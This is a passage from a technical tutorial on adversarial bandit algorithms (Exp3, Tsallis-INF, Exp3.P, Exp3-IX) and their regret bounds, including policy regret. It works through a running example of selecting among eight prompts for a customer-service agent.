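Σ_i p(i, t) × ℓ(i, t)²/p(i, t) = Σ_i ℓ(i, t)² ≤ K.

The rarer the arm, the larger the estimate, but the rarity cancels the size. Seldin reports that this step is known as "the bandit magic". Taking averages on both sides now gives

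E[learner's total loss] − (arm k's total loss) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The left side is the expected regret against arm k, because a difference in losses is a difference in rewards with the sign reversed. The inequality holds for every k, including the best arm.

All that remains is to choose η. Raising it shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and their sum is smallest where the two are equal, at η = √(2 ln K / (KT)). Each term is then √(KT ln K / 2), and the bound is

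√(2TK ln K).

In the running example, η is 0.0072 and the bound is 577 requests, as in the previous section. If the adversary reacts to earlier draws, the same argument works, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that it then bounds only the pseudo-regret.

### The price of seeing one result

The same proof works for Hedge with the true losses in place of the estimates. The probabilities add up to 1 and no loss exceeds 1, so q(t) is at most 1, instead of K as in Exp3. The bound becomes √(2T ln K), which is 204 in the running example. Exp3's bound is larger by a factor of √K, which is √8, or 2.83, here. This factor comes from seeing only one reward per round, and the next section shows that no algorithm can avoid it.

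The figure of 102 for Hedge comes from a sharper inequality, Hoeffding's lemma. If X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, then the average of exp(−ηX) is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8). This reduces the last term of the Hedge bound from ηT/2 to ηT/8, which halves the bound once η is chosen to minimize it. Exp3 can't use the lemma in this form because its estimates can exceed 1, going up to 1/p(i, t).

A company that can grade answers without a customer can therefore get the better guarantee by generating eight answers per request instead of one. This takes 70,000 extra answers over the run and lowers the guaranteed maximum loss from 577 requests to 102, which is about 147 extra answers for each request removed from the maximum loss.

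### Choosing the learning rate

The two terms in the bound correspond to two ways of losing requests. The term (ln K)/η is the cost of learning slowly. Take the earlier case of one prompt at 70% and seven at 60%, and suppose for a moment that every estimated total grows at exactly its average rate. The best prompt then gains 0.1 on each of the others per request, and with η = 0.0072 its share of the traffic develops like this:

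| Requests so far | Share of the best prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 23% |
| 2,500 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% |

Each request sent to a prompt other than the best loses 0.1, which adds up to about 288 lost requests, or (ln K)/η. A gap of 0.2 would give the same total, because the best prompt would come to dominate twice as fast but each misdirected request would lose twice as much.

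The term ηKT/2 accounts for the regret caused by noise in the estimates. After 1,000 requests split evenly among the eight prompts, the estimated total loss of a 60% prompt averages 400 with a standard deviation of about 55, while the best prompt's lead is only 100. With full information, the standard deviation would be about 15. A lower learning rate makes the program react less to these fluctuations, so they have time to average out.

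| Learning rate | (ln K)/η | ηKT/2 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00072 | 2,884 | 29 | 2,913 |
| 0.0036 | 577 | 144 | 721 |
| 0.0072 | 288 | 288 | 577 |
| 0.0144 | 144 | 577 | 721 |
| 0.072 | 29 | 2,884 | 2,913 |

A rate off by a factor of 2 raises the bound by only a quarter, but one off by a factor of 10 makes it five times as large. The rate of 0.5 from the hand-worked rounds would give a bound of 20,000, twice the number of requests.

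The bound is also pessimistic when most requests succeed, because the proof replaced Σ_i ℓ(i, t)² by K, as if every prompt failed on every request. With success rates of 70% and 60%, the eight losses add up to only 3.1 per request on average. At η = 0.0072, the noise term is then 112 and the bound is about 400. An operator who knew the failure rates in advance could raise η to 0.0116 and lower the bound to 359.

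### When the horizon is unknown

The best η depends on T, and a company often can't predict how many requests will come. Keeping a rate tuned for 10,000 requests does little harm at first, but the noise term grows by 2.9 for every 100 requests. At 100,000 requests the bound is 3,172, compared with 1,824 for a rate tuned to that length, and from then on the first bound grows almost in proportion to T.

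One remedy is to lower the rate as the run goes on. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for any rates η(t) that never increase, the pseudo-regret of Exp3 is at most

(K/2) Σ_t η(t) + (ln K)/η(T).

With η(t) = √(ln K / (tK)), this is at most 2√(TK ln K), or 816 in the running example. The bound is √2 times the one for a known horizon, but it holds at every T without retuning. The rate is 0.51 at the first request, 0.051 at request 100, and 0.0051 at request 10,000. The proof needs the rates to be non-increasing because a changing rate adds a term to the calculation each round, and that term is zero or negative, and so can be dropped from the bound, only when the rate stays the same or goes down.

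The other remedy is the *doubling trick*. The learner divides the run into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. At the start of each period, it discards what it has learned and restarts with the rate for that length. The regret bounds for the periods form a geometric series, so their sum is a constant times the last one. For Hedge, Seldin finds that the total can be up to √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.4, times the bound for a known horizon. The same sum for Exp3 gives a bound of about 1,970 requests in the running example. The learner would also restart from equal shares at request 8,192, when it should be sending most of the traffic to the best prompt. Seldin calls the decreasing rate more elegant and more efficient.

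### The original version, which used rewards

Auer and colleagues wrote their 2002 algorithm for rewards instead of losses, as a variant of the Hedge algorithm of Freund and Schapire. It divides the observed reward x by the probability of the draw and raises the arm's weight by a factor of exp(γx/(pK)). It also mixes some uniform choice into the probabilities:

p(i, t) = (1 − γ) × (arm i's share of the weights) + γ/K.

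For 10,000 requests and 8 prompts, the recommended γ is 0.031. Exp3 then sends about 311 requests to a prompt picked uniformly at random, and every prompt always has at least a 0.39% chance of being chosen.

Rewards and losses describe the same table, but only the reward version needs this extra exploration, because a draw changes the drawn arm's probability differently in the two versions. In the earlier example with two arms and η = 0.5, if the learner uses rewards without the uniform part and arm 1 succeeds twice in a row, arm 1's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.731 and then to 0.843, even if arm 2 would have succeeded both times as well. The more the learner uses an arm, the more successes it sees there, and it can get stuck. Auer and colleagues warn that the learner could then miss an arm that starts badly and gives high rewards later. With losses, the same two successes leave both arms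 at 0.5, and each failure lowers the probability of the arm just used, so the learner explores without the uniform part.

Using rewards also complicates the proof. The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 holds for x ≥ 0, but with rewards the exponent is positive, and exp(x) exceeds 1 + x + x²/2 when x > 0. Auer and colleagues instead use exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x², which holds only for x ≤ 1. The uniform part keeps the exponent within that limit, because an estimated reward can't exceed K/γ when every probability is at least γ/K.

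Their bound is 2.63 √(gK ln K), where g is any number known in advance to be at least the best arm's total reward. Taking g = T gives about 1,070 requests, nearly twice the loss version's 577. The reward version has the smaller bound when success is rare. If the company knows that no prompt can resolve more than 500 of the 10,000 requests, it can take g = 500, which gives a bound of 240. The bound stays below 577 as long as g is under about 2,900.

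Auer and colleagues also gave a method, Exp3.1, for when g and T are unknown. It starts with a small guess for g and restarts Exp3 with a guess four times as large whenever some arm's estimated total gets close to the current guess. Its regret bound has a constant of 10.5 instead of 2.63, plus some smaller terms. If the best prompt resolves 7,000 requests, the bound is about 3,700.

These bounds all concern the average over many runs, and a single run can be far worse. In the original version, the uniform part keeps probabilities above roughly 1/√T, so the variance of one estimate can be on the order of √T, and the variance of a total over T rounds can be on the order of T^(3/2). Auer and colleagues conclude that the regret of a run might be as large as T^(3/4), which is 1,000 for 10,000 requests before constants. The loss version sets no minimum probability, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note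 that the variance of its estimates can be arbitrarily large. The next section covers a modified version that limits the regret of a single run.

More recent work uses rewards without a minimum probability. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (Nikolaou and Terzi, 2026) extends Exp3 to a learner that picks a small set of items in each round, such as the members of a team, and sees only the value of the whole set. The algorithm subtracts 1 from every observed reward, so that it lies between −1 and 0 and the exponents can't be positive. This is the loss version with the sign reversed, so it needs no minimum probability.

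Nikolaou and Terzi proved regret of order √T over T rounds, then ran the algorithm ten times on each of three problems, for 10,000 or 100,000 rounds. It beat random choice and three published algorithms on all three problems. But a 2008 algorithm whose guarantee grows as T^(2/3) did better on two of them, and a recent algorithm did better on all three. They give two possible reasons. Their method sometimes picks fewer items than it could, and the high variance of importance-weighted estimates may slow learning over runs of this length.

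## How low regret can go, and which algorithm to choose

Exp3 keeps the average regret below 577 requests in the running example, and a better algorithm might lower that figure. There is a limit, though. Auer and colleagues proved that for every learner, every K of at least 2 and every T, some assignment of rewards makes the expected regret at least

(1/20) · min(√(KT), T).

For 8 prompts and 10,000 requests, this lower bound on regret is 14. A proof by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi gives a larger bound for 8 prompts, about 54.

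### Why no learner finds the better prompt in time

Suppose seven prompts each resolve 49.4% of requests and one resolves 50.6%, and the learner doesn't know which one is better. If it split the requests evenly, each prompt would get 1,250. A success rate measured on 1,250 requests has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the 1.2-point gap.

The proof extends this to every learner. In the starting case, all eight prompts resolve 49.4%. The learner uses the prompts 10,000 times in total, an average of 1,250 uses per prompt. In the second case, prompt i resolves 50.6% instead, and the learner can detect the change only from that prompt's results. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart from data, grows by about 2ε² with each use of prompt i, where ε is the gap of 0.0124. Over 1,250 uses it reaches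 0.38.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two worlds by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 0.44 here. The share of requests that go to prompt i, averaged over the eight possible choices of i, can therefore rise from 12.5% to at most 56%. At least 44% of the requests still go to worse prompts, and each of those loses 0.0124 on average, so the total regret is at least 54.

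Regret is largest when the gap between the better prompt and the others is of order √(K/T), because the learner would find the better prompt sooner if the gap were larger, and each mistake would add less regret if it were smaller. Multiplying this gap by T gives regret of order √(KT).

The construction uses fixed success rates, so the limit applies even to a learner that knows the rates won't change. This is consistent with the ln T bounds for fixed rates, because those keep the gap between the arms fixed as T grows, while here the gap shrinks. Auer and colleagues note that their result rules out any bound of the form T^a (ln K)^b with a < 1, so no algorithm can avoid the factor √K in Exp3's bound. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, by Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, shows that the worst-case regret stays as large even if a single arm is the best choice in every round.

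### Removing the logarithm: INF and Tsallis-INF

Exp3's bound exceeds √(KT) by a factor of √(2 ln K), and the ln K is the part that grows with the number of arms. Audibert and Bubeck removed it in 2009 with a family of rules called INF, for "implicitly normalized forecaster". Where Exp3 divides by the sum of the weights, INF shifts all the estimated totals by a common amount C, chosen so that the probabilities

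p(i) = ψ(C − L̂(i))

add up to 1. If ψ is an exponential function, shifting and dividing come to the same thing, and the rule is Exp3. Audibert and Bubeck used a power, ψ(x) = (−ηx)^(−q) with q > 1.

The two rules also differ in their *regulariser*, the part of an optimisation problem that rewards spreading the choices. Exp3's probabilities are the ones that minimise

Σ p(i) L̂(i) + (1/η) Σ p(i) ln p(i).

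Without the second sum, all the probability would go to the arm with the smallest estimated loss. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, replace that sum with one based on the Tsallis entropy, and minimise

Σ p(i) L̂(i) − (4/η) Σ √p(i).

The solution is p(i) = 4 / (η (L̂(i) − x))², where x is the number below all the totals that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With their learning rate for round t, η = 2/√t, this simplifies to

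p(i) = t / (L̂(i) − x)².

The other steps are the same as in Exp3. A program finds x by Newton's method, starting from the previous round's x and repeating

x ← x − (Σ p(i) − 1) / (η Σ p(i)^(3/2))

a few times. On the first request of the running example, x is −2.83 and every prompt has a probability of 12.5%. If the chosen prompt fails, its total becomes 8. On the second request its probability is 1.4%, and the other seven have 14.1% each.

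Zimmert and Seldin prove that the pseudo-regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 at every T, with no need to set the horizon in advance. In the running example this bound is 1,132, which is larger than Exp3's bounds of 577 for a known horizon and 816 for an unknown one. The bound has no logarithmic factor, but its constant of 4 keeps it above Exp3's unknown-horizon bound until K passes about 55.

A less noisy loss estimate lowers the constant multiplying √(KT) in the bound. It measures each loss relative to 1/2, so the estimate is (ℓ − 1/2)/p + 1/2 for the drawn arm and 1/2 for every other arm. Arms whose probability is very small keep the ordinary estimate. With η = 4/√t, the bound becomes 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16. For eight prompts, this is lower than Exp3's bound for an unknown horizon once there are more than about 150,000 requests.

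The bounds poorly predict how fast the two algorithms learn on ordinary data. As in the previous section, we assume one prompt at 70% and seven at 60%, with every estimated total growing at its average rate.

| Requests so far | Best prompt's share, Exp3 | Best prompt's share, Tsallis-INF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 64% |
| 2,500 | 46% | 81% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 94% |

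On this simplified calculation, Tsallis-INF loses about 165 requests over the run and Exp3 loses 288. Noise in the estimates would add to both.

### An average can hide bad runs

All these bounds are on regret averaged over many runs, but a company has only one run. Suppose it has two prompts, and on the first 5,000 requests prompt A always earns 1 and prompt B always earns 0.5. On the last 5,000, A earns 0 and B earns 1. B is the best fixed arm, with a total of 7,500. Exp3's learning rate for two arms is 0.0083, and its regret bound is 167.

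Suppose that after 2,500 requests B's estimated loss is 1,100 above A's, a little less than the true difference of 1,250. B's probability is then about 1 in 9,500. A never fails in this half, so the probabilities don't change until the learner draws B. The learner has a 23% chance of drawing B in the next 2,500 requests, and the first draw adds 0.5 × 9,500, or about 4,750, to B's estimated loss.

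| | Learner doesn't draw B | Learner draws B once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 77% | 23% |
| B's estimated deficit at request 5,000 | 1,100 | about 5,850 |
| After the change | moves to B after about 1,100 failures | stays with A to the end |
| Total reward | about 8,800 | about 4,900 |
| Regret | about −1,300 | about 2,600 |

The average regret over the two outcomes is about −400, well within the bound, yet nearly one run in four loses a quarter of all requests. Regret can be negative, so a small average doesn't limit how often a large regret occurs. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, report more generally that Exp3's realised regret can be proportional to T with a probability that does not vanish as T grows.

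Tsallis-INF uses the same kind of estimate but has a milder form of the problem. In the same position it would give B a probability of 0.19%, and drawing B would add about 265 to its estimated loss. Even so, for a large class of regularisers that includes Exp3's, the variance of the regret can reach order T², the largest possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Exp3.P: a bonus for rarely used arms

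The remedy of Auer and colleagues is to overestimate the rewards of arms the learner seldom tries. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version of their algorithm, Exp3.P, the estimated reward in each round is

(x + β) / p for the arm drawn, and β / p for every other arm,

where x is the observed reward. For the running example and a 5% chance of failure, β is 0.008. A prompt with a probability of 1% then gains 0.8 per request without being used, while one at 50% gains 0.016. With a probability of at least 95%, no prompt's true total exceeds its estimated total by more than 637, so an unlucky draw can't bury a good prompt. Exp3.P also sends a fraction γ of the requests, 4.3% here, to a prompt picked uniformly at random.

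If δ is the accepted chance of failure, the regret of a single run is at most

5.15 √(KT ln(K/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5% this is about 3,280. The original 2002 theorem gives about 6,500.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also average the high-probability bound over all δ to bound the expected regret of Exp3.P, at about 2,300 here. Unlike the expected-regret bound for Exp3, this bound also holds against adaptive adversaries.

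### Exp3-IX: a limit on every estimate

The uniform choices cost something on every run, even after the learner has found the good prompts, and the cost rises with the number of bad ones. Many researchers believed that a high-probability guarantee required them. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that it doesn't. His algorithm, Exp3-IX, is the loss version of Exp3 with one change. The drawn arm's estimate is

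ℓ / (p + γ) instead of ℓ / p,

with γ equal to half the learning rate. The estimator comes from Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*. IX stands for "implicit exploration", which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore". Explicit exploration changes the probabilities of the draws, and implicit exploration changes only the loss estimates.

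In the running example γ is 0.0036, so no single estimate can exceed 277. The average estimate is below the true loss, at 97% of it for a prompt with a probability of 12.5%, 74% at 1%, and under 3% at 0.01%. Rarely used prompts look better than they are, so the learner returns to them sooner. In the two-prompt example, the draw that added 4,750 to B's estimated loss would add 117, and the learner would move to B about 1,200 failures after the change.

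The proof needs a limit on how far an estimated total can exceed the true one. Neu considers the quantity exp(2γ × (estimated total − true total)) and shows that its average never increases from one round to the next. It starts at 1, so Markov's inequality limits the chance that it ever becomes large. With probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's estimated total loss is above the true one by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γ), which is 704 requests here for δ = 5%. The rest of the argument follows the proof for Exp3, and gives

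2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ).

For δ = 5%, this is about 2,180. The last line of Neu's proof before he simplifies it gives about 1,670. The algorithm doesn't use δ, so the bounds for every δ apply to the same run. With a decreasing learning rate, the algorithm doesn't need to know T, but the bound rises to about 3,080.

Neu compared Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on ten arms over a million rounds, running each algorithm 50 times at learning rates from a hundredth to a hundred times the recommended one. Eight arms had an average loss of 0.5 and a ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, which made it the best arm overall. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P, and after the shift it was much less sensitive to the learning rate than Exp3. It still drew every arm about √T times in several of his experiments, although nothing in the algorithm forces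 it to, and Neu left open whether that much exploration is necessary. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore showed that high-probability bounds of this kind are close to the best possible.

### Low regret if the rates turn out to be fixed

An operator who suspects that the success rates are fixed, but isn't sure, would like regret of order ln T if they are and √(KT) if they aren't. Researchers call such a guarantee "best of both worlds". Bubeck and Slivkins gave the first one in 2012. Their algorithm starts as if the rates were fixed and switches permanently to an adversarial method if it detects evidence that they aren't. It requires T in advance, and both of its bounds have extra logarithmic factors.

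Tsallis-INF achieves both rates with a single rule and no test. The reason is visible in the formula for its probabilities. If an arm is worse than the best one by Δ per round, its estimated total is about Δt behind after t rounds, so its probability is about

t / (Δt)² = 1 / (Δ²t).

The learner should play a worse arm with probability about 1/(Δ²t) in round t. With less exploration, it would misidentify the best arm too often, and with more, it would waste rounds. Each use of the worse arm adds Δ to the expected regret, so the total over T rounds is about (ln T)/Δ. Exp3's probability of playing a worse arm follows an exponential curve, and no constant learning rate makes it match 1/(Δ²t).

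For fixed rates with a unique best arm, Zimmert and Seldin prove that the pseudo-regret is at most

Σ (4 ln T + 12)/Δ(i) + 4 ln T + 1/Δ_min + √K + 8,

where the sum runs over the worse arms and Δ_min is the smallest gap. The table uses one prompt at 70% and seven at 60%.

| Requests | Exp3, any rewards | Tsallis-INF, any rewards | Tsallis-INF, fixed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 577 | 1,132 | 3,476 |
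| 1,000,000 | 5,768 | 11,315 | 4,784 |
| 10,000,000 | 18,240 | 35,778 | 5,438 |

Both Tsallis-INF bounds hold when the gaps are fixed, so regret is at most the smaller of the two. The logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one at about 140,000 requests.

The success rates don't have to be fixed. They may all rise and fall together, for example because requests are harder on Mondays, as long as the gaps between the prompts stay the same. A limited number of requests may also break this pattern. If an outage changes the rewards on 100 requests, the bound rises by at most 200. If a faulty product release reverses the order of two prompts for half the run, the disturbance is too large, and only the √(KT) bound is useful. Zimmert and Seldin's proof requires a unique best arm, though their experiments suggest that the algorithm doesn't.

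The guarantee covers only pseudo-regret because an algorithm with the optimal pseudo-regret for fixed rates can have neither the optimal high-probability regret against an adversary nor the optimal expected regret against an adaptive one. Auer and Chiang proved this in 2016. An operator therefore has to choose between the optimal pseudo-regret when rates are fixed and the best high-probability guarantee for a single run.

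In simulations with fixed rates near 50%, Zimmert and Seldin found Tsallis-INF clearly better than Exp3 and UCB but slightly worse than Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. In an environment they built so that the rates moved but the gaps between them stayed fixed, UCB and Thompson sampling had regret nearly proportional to T, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

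### Faster draws and shared feedback

The plain version of Exp3 adds up all K weights in every round. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (Sato and Ito, 2025) stores them in a binary tree whose nodes each hold the sum of the two nodes below. A draw follows one path down the tree, and an update changes the sums along one path up, so both take about log₂ K steps. A second version takes a constant number of steps on average. It draws from a table of slightly outdated weights, corrects for the difference by rejecting some draws, and rebuilds the table every K rounds. Both versions draw arms with the same probabilities as plain Exp3, so the regret bound is the same.

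For 8 prompts, the time saved is trivial compared with the time a language model takes to answer. It could matter for prompts assembled from parts, since eight slots with four wordings each give 65,536 combinations. But Exp3's regret bound is below T only when T exceeds 2K ln K, which is about 1.45 million requests for that many arms.

Feedback from related arms can lower the regret. Suppose the arms are agent policies that differ only in how many attempts they allow, from one to eight, and the loss combines failure with the cost of the attempts. A run with a limit of six also shows what would have happened under every lower limit. A *feedback graph* records such relations with an arrow from each arm to every arm whose loss it reveals. The achievable regret depends on α, the size of the largest group of arms in which none reveals another. α is 1 in this example and K in an ordinary bandit.

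The best possible regret for such graphs is of order √(αT), ignoring logarithms, provided that the learner sees each arm's loss either by playing that arm or by playing any other arm. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves this to √(αL*) + α, where L* is the total loss of the best arm. If the best attempt limit has a total loss of 3,000 over 10,000 requests, the bound falls from 100 to about 56, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 283 when each run reveals only its own arm. The earlier bound in terms of L* depended on the smallest number of groups that cover the arms, where all arms in a group must reveal one another. Here that number is 8, because no two limits reveal each other. The new result assumes a fixed, known graph and an oblivious adversary, and the omitted constants and logarithms could matter over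 10,000 requests.

In other problems, how much a choice reveals depends on its outcome. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, study a program that answers each question with a set of candidate labels and aims to include the true one at a chosen rate. Each arm is a threshold that controls the set's size. If the set contains the true label, the program learns the label and can score every threshold. If not, it knows that every smaller set would also have missed. They built these inferences into Exp3.P, and the resulting algorithm performed about as well as an earlier method that always sees the true label.

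### Choosing an algorithm

Exp3-IX is the safest choice for a single run of 10,000 requests with 8 prompts and a real chance that their ranking will change, because its regret bound holds with high probability for a single run, not just on average. Tsallis-INF suits longer runs in which the gaps between prompts probably stay the same. The figures below are for 8 prompts and 10,000 requests, and the high-probability bounds hold in 95% of runs.

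| Algorithm | Bound | In the example | Needed beforehand | Prefer it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, constant rate | √(2KT ln K), pseudo-regret | 577 | T | there are many separate runs and the average matters |
| Exp3, decreasing rate | 2√(KT ln K), pseudo-regret | 816 | nothing | the same, with an unknown horizon |
| Tsallis-INF | 4√(KT) + 1, or order ln T with fixed gaps, pseudo-regret | 1,132 | nothing | the run is long and the gaps are probably stable |
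| Exp3.P | 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)), single run | 3,280 | T and δ | an existing system already uses the reward version |
| Exp3-IX | 2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ), single run | 2,180 | T (3,080 without it) | there is one run and a bad outcome would be costly |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | order √(αL*) + α, expected regret | depends on the graph | the feedback graph | one choice reveals the losses of other arms |

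## When rewards react to earlier choices

The bounds in the last two sections limit the gap between the learner's total and the total of the best column in the reward table. If a choice can change later rows, that column's total is no longer what the company would have earned by using that column's prompt throughout.

Suppose the customer-service agent keeps a file of notes, which it reads before each request and rewrites afterwards. Under prompt P8 it writes notes so confused that the next request fails whichever prompt handles it. Under the other prompts it writes clear notes, and P1 then resolves 70% of requests. A learner that uses P8 for all 10,000 requests resolves at most the first one. Every later row of its table contains only zeros, so no column total exceeds 1, and the regret is at most 1. Using P1 for every request would have resolved about 7,000.

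*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an abstract version of this example. The learner finds an arm that, when played, makes every arm's loss 1 in the next round, and keeps playing it. It has only learned "how to make its competitors look bad", yet its regret stays below a constant, which is as good as regret can get.

### Policy regret

To see where the definition goes wrong, write the loss in round t as a function of every choice up to that round, f_t(A(1), ..., A(t)). Ordinary regret against arm i is then the average of

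Σ f_t(A(1), ..., A(t)) − Σ f_t(A(1), ..., A(t−1), i).

The second sum adds up arm i's rewards over all rounds, but those rewards depend on the arms the learner actually played. A learner couldn't collect this total by always playing arm i, because playing it in round 1 would have changed the history that determines the rewards in round 2.

*Policy regret* replaces the second sum with what arm i would have lost if the learner had played it from the start:

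E[ Σ f_t(A(1), ..., A(t)) ] − min_i Σ f_t(i, i, ..., i),

with t copies of i in round t. The two definitions agree when the adversary is oblivious, because f_t then depends only on the current choice. In the notes example, the learner that always uses P8 has an ordinary regret of at most 1 and a policy regret of about 7,000.

### Why no learner can guarantee low policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that for every learner there is an environment in which policy regret grows in proportion to T. In their proof, y is any arm that the learner has a positive probability p of playing in round 1. Every arm has a loss of 0 in that round. From round 2 on, every arm has a loss of 1 if the learner played y first, and 0 otherwise.

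The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). Playing any arm other than y from the start would have given zero loss, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1). The ordinary regret is 0 because all arms have the same loss in every round.

With 8 prompts, at least one has a probability of 1/8 or more in round 1, so the average policy regret can be at least 1,250 of 10,000 requests. If that probability is exactly 1/8, one run in eight loses every request after the first, and the others lose nothing. Learning can't prevent this, because the first informative result arrives after the damage is permanent. A milder real case would be an agent whose first batch of emails gets the company's address permanently blocked.

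An environment can defeat Exp3 in particular by repeating its calculations and setting each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 currently gives it. Exp3's probabilities then converge to the uniform distribution and its total loss grows in proportion to T, whereas always playing any one arm would have led to a sublinear loss.

When the loss version of Exp3 draws an arm with probability p, it incurs a loss of p and divides it by p, so each draw adds exactly 1 to that arm's estimated total loss. Each draw lowers that arm's probability, which keeps the eight probabilities near 1/8. The expected loss in a round is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is never below 1/8, so Exp3 loses at least 1,250 requests on average.

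A company that used P1 throughout would do far better. After t uses, P1's estimated total loss would be t and the others' would be 0, so the environment would set P1's loss to exp(−ηt) / (7 + exp(−ηt)). With η = 0.0072, these losses add up to about 19 over the whole run. Exp3's policy regret is therefore about 1,230, although its ordinary regret is close to 0. No real group of customers would behave like this, but the example shows that the guarantee of √(2TK ln K) can hold even when policy regret is large.

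### Holding each prompt for a batch

A guarantee becomes possible if choices stop affecting losses after a fixed number of rounds. An environment has *memory m* if the loss in each round depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0. The notes example has memory 1 if the agent rewrites the whole file at every request, so that only the previous prompt's notes survive.

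Arora, Dekel and Tewari turn any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret. Here is their method with Exp3:

1. Choose a batch length τ greater than m.
2. Draw a prompt with Exp3's probabilities and use it for τ requests in a row.
3. Give Exp3 the average loss over those requests, as if the batch had been a single round.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next batch.

Suppose Exp3's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J). The policy regret of the batched version is then at most

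τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The proof takes one batch at a time. Take any arm i, and suppose the learner plays it for a whole batch after its real history. From round m + 1 of the batch onwards, the current choice and the m before it are all i, so the losses are the same as if the learner had played i from the start. Only the first m losses can differ, each by at most 1. Comparing the learner with arm i played only in that batch, instead of from the start, therefore changes the result by at most m per batch.

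There are at most T/τ batches, so these errors add up to at most Tm/τ. Exp3 receives averages over τ requests, so its regret R(T/τ) is multiplied by τ to give the regret over individual requests. The last term covers the requests left over at the end, of which there may be up to τ − 1.

Exp3's bound of √(2JK ln K) can serve as R(J) even though the environment reacts, because the proof compares the learner with one fixed arm at a time and so needs only a bound on pseudo-regret. For the running example with m = 1, the three terms are:

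| Batch length τ | τR(T/τ) | Tm/τ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 816 | 5,000 | 5,818 |
| 5 | 1,290 | 2,000 | 3,295 |
| 10 | 1,824 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| 11 | 1,913 | 909 | 2,833 |
| 20 | 2,580 | 500 | 3,100 |
| 50 | 4,079 | 200 | 4,329 |

With short batches, the previous prompt still affects too many requests, and with long ones, Exp3 has too few rounds to learn from. The best length is 10 or 11, which gives a regret bound of about 2,830 requests, nearly five times the 577 that Exp3 guarantees when earlier choices don't affect rewards.

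This is a weak guarantee for a run of 10,000 requests. If the best prompt would have resolved 7,000 of them, the learner resolves at least 4,170 on average. In the example with one prompt at 70% and seven at 60%, a company that picked a prompt at random and kept it would resolve 6,125 on average. The bound is useful only if a poor choice of prompt would lower the share of requests resolved by more than 28 percentage points. The batched learner may well do better than its bound, since the term Tm/τ assumes that every switch ruins a request that would otherwise have succeeded.

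With the best τ, the bound is close to

3 · (mK ln K / 2)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

so the regret per request still shrinks as the run gets longer, though slowly. At a million requests the best batch length is about 49 and the bound is 60,800, or 6.1% of requests. At 100 million it is 1.3%. A longer memory raises the bound too. At 10,000 requests it is about 4,860 for m = 5, with batches of 31, and about 7,740 for m = 20, with batches of 78.

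An operator who doesn't know m can still use batches, but with a worse guarantee. Arora, Dekel and Tewari choose τ without using m, and their bound grows in proportion to m + 1. It starts from the original Exp3's larger regret bound and comes to about 4,530 requests for m = 1. An operator who does know m can also leave the first m results of each batch out of the average. The average then depends only on the prompt in use, so the algorithm inside the batches needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries. Replacing Exp3 with Exp3.S extends the method to switching regret. Each time the comparator changes arm, it can affect one more batch, which adds τ to the bound.

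Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, reach regret of the same order, (mK ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), without fixed batches. Their algorithm mostly exploits what it has learned, but starts m-round exploration phases at random times. They developed it for combining several methods of managing a computer's cache, where the learner sees a method's cost only after consulting it for several steps in a row. Fixed batches fail in that problem because an adversary can place every cost at the boundary between two batches, where the learner never sees it.

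### Switching costs and the T^(2/3) limit

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the batching method's T^(2/3) regret is due to the difficulty of the problem and not a weakness of the method, even though ordinary regret can stay at order √T. They studied the simplest environment with memory 1, in which an oblivious adversary fixes the reward table and the learner also loses 1 each time it changes arms. A website faces this kind of penalty if changing its content too often annoys its users.

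In their construction, the losses of all arms move up and down together along a random path, and one arm, chosen at random, always has a loss lower by a small amount ε. A learner that stays with one arm can't tell whether that arm is the lower one. It can only find out by switching, and it learns very little from one switch because the path moves at the same time.

Ignoring logarithms, the learner needs about K/ε² switches to find the better arm, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it doesn't find the arm, it loses about εT. The adversary sets ε to (K/T)^(1/3), which makes both losses of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), so the learner can't avoid a loss of that order.

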